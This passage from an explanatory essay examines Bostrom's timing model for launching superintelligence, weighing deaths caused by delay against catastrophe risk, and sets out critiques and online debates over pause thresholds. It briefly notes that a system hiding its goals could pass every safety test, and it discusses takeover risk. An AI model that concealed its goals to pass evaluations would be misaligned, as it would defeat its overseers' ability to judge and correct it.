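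He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that after a successful launch everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If people must choose between launching now and never launching, launching raises their life expectancy even at a 97% risk of killing everyone, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 42 years. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, launching raises life expectancy only when the risk is below about 33%.

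People can also wait for the AI to become safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the yearly death rate is m0 = 1/40 before launch and m1 = 1/1400 after a successful launch, and the risk of catastrophe falls steadily at rate λ. His formula for the best launch date implies launching once the risk falls to (m0 − m1) / (m0 + λ).

Suppose the risk is 50% and λ is 0.1, so a year of waiting removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. Another year then raises the chance of a successful launch by about 5 percentage points and loses about 1.2 points because some people who would have benefited die first, so waiting is better. Once the risk has fallen to 19%, the gain and the loss from another year are both about 1.9 points, so it is time to launch.

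| λ | Yearly fall in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait from a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress, because waiting is pointless when progress is slow and needn't last long when it is fast. The hardest result to accept is in the first row, where the best choice is to launch immediately despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

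The best wait depends heavily on the death rate. Bostrom's m0 implies that 2.5% of people die each year, because he turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant yearly risk. The actual rate is about a third of that, since most people alive today are young and unlikely to die soon. With a starting risk of 50% and λ = 0.1, a constant death rate of 0.8% raises the best wait from 9.5 years to 20. The true figure is probably between these, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age.

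Bostrom also tests other assumptions, using a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year. The best wait is 9.4 years in the basic model. It rises to 11.3 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, and falls to 6.7 if life after the launch is also twice as good. Adding a typical aversion to gambling with one's life raises it to 8.4 years, with a 21% risk at launch. Even an infinitely good future wouldn't justify an immediate launch at 50%, because people would first want to improve their chance of reaching it. With the 3% discount, the highest risk that could justify an immediate launch is about 34%.

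The best launch date also depends on age. At λ = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, someone with 10 years left should want to launch after about a month, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait 13 years. Bostrom thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are sick, old or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

### Waiting after the AI exists

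Bostrom then lets the rate of safety progress vary. He expects progress to be fastest just after AGI arrives, for the reasons in section 6, and then to slow as the easiest problems run out. In one scenario AGI already exists, and the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. Someone who starts at a 50% risk should wait 1.3 years and launch at 26%, while someone who starts at 80% should wait 6.3 years and launch at 32%.

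This pattern is why Bostrom advises moving fast and slowing down only near the end (quoted in section 6). In another scenario, AGI is 20 years away, and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then. In his model, the best choice is to pause for 11 months after AGI arrives and launch at a risk of about 10%. But if people can also speed up development as much as they like, the best choice is to build AGI immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch at a risk of 26%. They would accept an extra 16 percentage points of risk to launch almost 20 years sooner. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding catastrophe would count this against the model.

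Other dangers may also change while a finished system is held back. Bostrom fears that nearly general AI could spread biological weapons or provoke a major war. In the scenario where AGI already exists, with a starting risk of 80%, doubling the death rate cuts the best wait from 6.3 years to 2.6. If a medical breakthrough achieved without superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, the best wait would rise to 18 years. Bostrom considers a sudden rise in deaths more likely than a sudden fall, because new medicines need long trials and then time to reach most of the world.

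He also considers what people should do if they don't know how dangerous the system is. They start out treating seven risk levels, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Each time safety work removes a fifth of the remaining risk, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They should launch sooner if it keeps passing and continue working if it keeps failing. In the scenario where AGI already exists, the average wait is 1.4 years if the true initial risk was 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%.

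The tests can make people more or less cautious. In one scenario they double the average wait from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15% to 17%. The overall benefit is small, at most 3.6% in his measure of expected welfare, partly because each test reveals so little. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them. The analysis also assumes that a dangerous system cannot cheat. A system that hid its goals, as section 3 discussed, could pass every test, and people following this policy would launch it sooner.

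### If the solution comes all at once

Bostrom's models assume that each year of safety work removes some risk. Suppose instead, as in the breakthrough case of section 2, that a complete solution arrives at random at a rate of λ a year, that everyone recognises it when it arrives, and that launching without it always carries the same risk p.

Launching now gives people a 1 − p chance of gaining 1,400 years. Waiting for the solution is worth as much to them as a launch that succeeds with probability (m1 + λ) / (m0 + λ). The small m1 in the numerator accounts for the life they live while waiting. Waiting is therefore better if p is above (m0 − m1) / (m0 + λ), the same threshold as with steady progress. For a person who starts at a 50% risk with λ = 0.1, waiting is better in both cases.

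But the best policy once people start waiting is very different. With steady progress, they should launch after 9.5 years, at a risk of 19%. With random arrival, there is a 39% chance that no solution has come by then, in which case launching is still as dangerous as on the first day. Their prospects are the same as when they decided to wait, so they should keep waiting until the solution arrives. There is a 5% chance that this takes more than 30 years.

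With this policy, an average person has an 80% chance of living to see a safe launch, compared with 64% under steady progress at the same rate. The difference comes from being able to launch as soon as the solution arrives and at no other time, so a fixed deadline would lose much of this advantage. If alignment needs a breakthrough, ten years of pausing without one don't weaken the case for an eleventh, provided that those years haven't changed the estimate of λ.

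The table shows how likely a solution must be each year for waiting to be worthwhile. The last column uses the present death rate, which is more accurate for the next few years.

| Risk of launching without a solution | Needed rate, Bostrom's death rate | Needed rate, present death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% a year | 6.5% a year |
| 20% | 9.6% a year | 2.8% a year |
| 50% | 2.4% a year | 0.7% a year |
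| 80% | 0.5% a year | 0.1% a year |

Someone who thinks an unaligned launch would probably be fatal should wait for a solution even if one is very unlikely to come in any given year, but someone who puts the risk at 10% should wait only if a solution is fairly likely to come soon.

In practice, years of failure should lower people's estimate of λ, as in section 2's example of a problem with a breakthrough rate of either 50% or 2% a year. With Bostrom's death rate and a 50% launch risk, people in that example should launch after about ten years without a solution. If the lower rate were 3% instead of 2%, they should never launch without one. Nobody can estimate such rates to within a percentage point, so we can't use the model to decide when a long pause should end.

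People may also think they have a solution when they don't. If one in three apparent solutions is false and leaves the risk at 50%, the rate needed to justify waiting rises from 2.4% to 3.5% a year. False solutions make waiting less valuable, but they make it more important to check a solution before using it.

### Counting future generations

The case for waiting looks quite different if people who don't exist yet also matter. Bostrom calls this the *impersonal* perspective, and he took it in earlier work. As he now summarises it, "Astronomical Waste" (2003) showed that even very long delays to technology can be best if they lower existential risk, the risk of losing humanity's long-term future. A few decades of deaths are terrible, but so many more people could live later that their lives outweigh those deaths.

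In a 2013 paper quoted in Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. That is at least 100 million lives, more than the 62 million that a year's delay could cost. On this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point, as long as nothing else goes wrong in the meantime. The main cost of waiting is then that something else might destroy humanity first, so Binder's model is a better guide than Bostrom's new one.

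*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* traces the belief that AI needs different treatment from ordinary policy questions, such as housing or medicine, to this 2003 essay. The philosopher David Thorstad has attacked the underlying claim that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable. According to *Summary*, an account of his argument, the claim requires a "time of perils", a period of high risk that lasts less than 50 centuries and is followed by a risk below 1% a century. Each century would also have to be more valuable than the last. If the risk stays high forever, humanity probably won't survive long enough to have a huge future, so averting one danger is worth much less. Thorstad examined three arguments for a time of perils and found them unconvincing. People who expect aligned superintelligence to protect humanity permanently have a reason to believe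 in a time of perils, but they have to defend that expectation.

### Objections to Bostrom's premises

Häggström finds it reckless to publish a calculation that counts only people alive today and to leave future generations for later work. He fears that policymakers, or company leaders who want to go faster, will treat the results as advice. Responding to similar criticism online, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complex ethical position and thinks it is useful to examine the parts separately.

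One critic answered that the premise decides the result, since people should obviously gamble heavily on AI if only the present generation counts and only AI can make it nearly immortal. The critic added that governments do plan for people who don't exist yet, for instance by storing nuclear waste safely for centuries. Bostrom countered that governments spend far more on amenities for the living and often leave later generations with large debts. Governments probably do care about future people, but much less than the impersonal view requires. Even this limited concern changes the answer, because a modest dislike of human extinction, beyond the deaths themselves, lowers the risk people should accept.

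Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive now want more than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to be happy or the world not to end, or they may want to live in a world they understand. In the surgery comparison, a planner in effect decides when to operate without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that caring about children favours waiting, while caring about elderly parents favours hurrying. He thinks a wish for the world not to end belongs in a separate, impersonal analysis.

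Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he complains that the paper never mentions consent. He expects most people to refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. His guess is plausible, though nobody has measured this carefully. People who refuse may value something the model leaves out, such as the survival of their community.

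Bostrom notes that the paper's risk figure could also stand for the expected share of people who die. By his arithmetic, people should then accept a plan that kills 97% of humanity for certain and gives the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years. A critic thought almost everyone would find this deal repugnant, though it has the same value in the model as the original gamble.

The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. The commenter cousin_it fears that a few powerful people could align AI with themselves and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Another commenter replied that the powerful would have no economic use for human servants once machines did everything better, and a third answered that they might still enjoy dominating people. If servitude were as bad as a long life after a successful launch is good, each percentage point of servitude risk would count as much as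 two of extinction risk. Solving alignment would not remove this danger, because the AI would be doing what its owners want.

Bostrom treats the possibility that people will live longer without superintelligence as a variation on his main model, but doesn't estimate how likely it is. A commenter considered this a serious gap because much of the paper's force comes from the daily death toll. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify waiting longer, but said it has been slow so far. He also thinks existing methods of preserving bodies at very low temperatures may be good enough for later revival, though hardly anyone uses them.

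### The price of a year

The dispute can be reduced to how many percentage points of extinction risk a year's delay must remove to be worthwhile. In online debates about slowing AI, people have proposed figures that differ by a factor of 500.

| Risk a year's delay must remove | Who proposed it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | A participant who counts all living people equally | About 1% of people die each year |
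| 0.7 points | The same participant, giving more weight to friends and family | They are younger than average |
| 0.1 points | A participant who assumes that governments are already acting carefully | Each extra year brings a chance of about 1% that a shock puts AI in worse hands |
| 0.01 points | A critic of the 0.1 figure | A guess at what society would endorse |
| 0.002 points | The participant who proposed 0.1 | Leaves out the danger of shocks |

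The critic doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year earlier. The participant who had proposed the figure answered that governments already live with nuclear risks that they could reduce at some cost. Another objection, to the 1% rule, was that someone who accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year to save a year each time would have a 63% chance of causing extinction within a century.

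Another participant did the calculation for takeover instead of extinction. They put the risk of takeover at 30%, judged it about as bad as 60% of people dying, and considered a year's delay as bad as 0.5% of people dying. On those numbers, waiting a year is worthwhile if it removes about a fortieth of the takeover risk, or 0.75 percentage points. They thought a well-timed two-year pause would cut the risk by a third to a half, or 10 to 15 points, compared with the 1.5 needed to justify it. An opponent of pausing put the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at 4% and doubted that a one-year pause would reduce it meaningfully. Under a 1% rule, a year's pause would have to remove a quarter of that risk.

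Lifland's estimates from section 9 can be roughly compared with the rules in the table. Even his least productive step, from domestic regulation to three years of takeoff with sabotage, removes more than 3 points of takeover risk per added year. If takeover is about as bad as three-fifths of people dying, that is worth 2 points of extinction risk, twice what the strictest rule requires. On the curve through his plans C and A, each added year meets the 1% rule until takeoff is about 11 years long. People who would wait a year for a reduction of 0.1 or 0.01 points would keep waiting until the curve reaches zero risk, at about 27 years, though the curve shouldn't be trusted that far out.

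On Lifland's figures, the moral disagreement matters little for delays of a few months or years but a great deal for a treaty meant to last decades. One participant in the debates, who was willing to reason from the 1% rule, thought a delay of about ten years would probably still make sense. The same person saw about a 7% chance that the world's response comes close to what that rule would justify.
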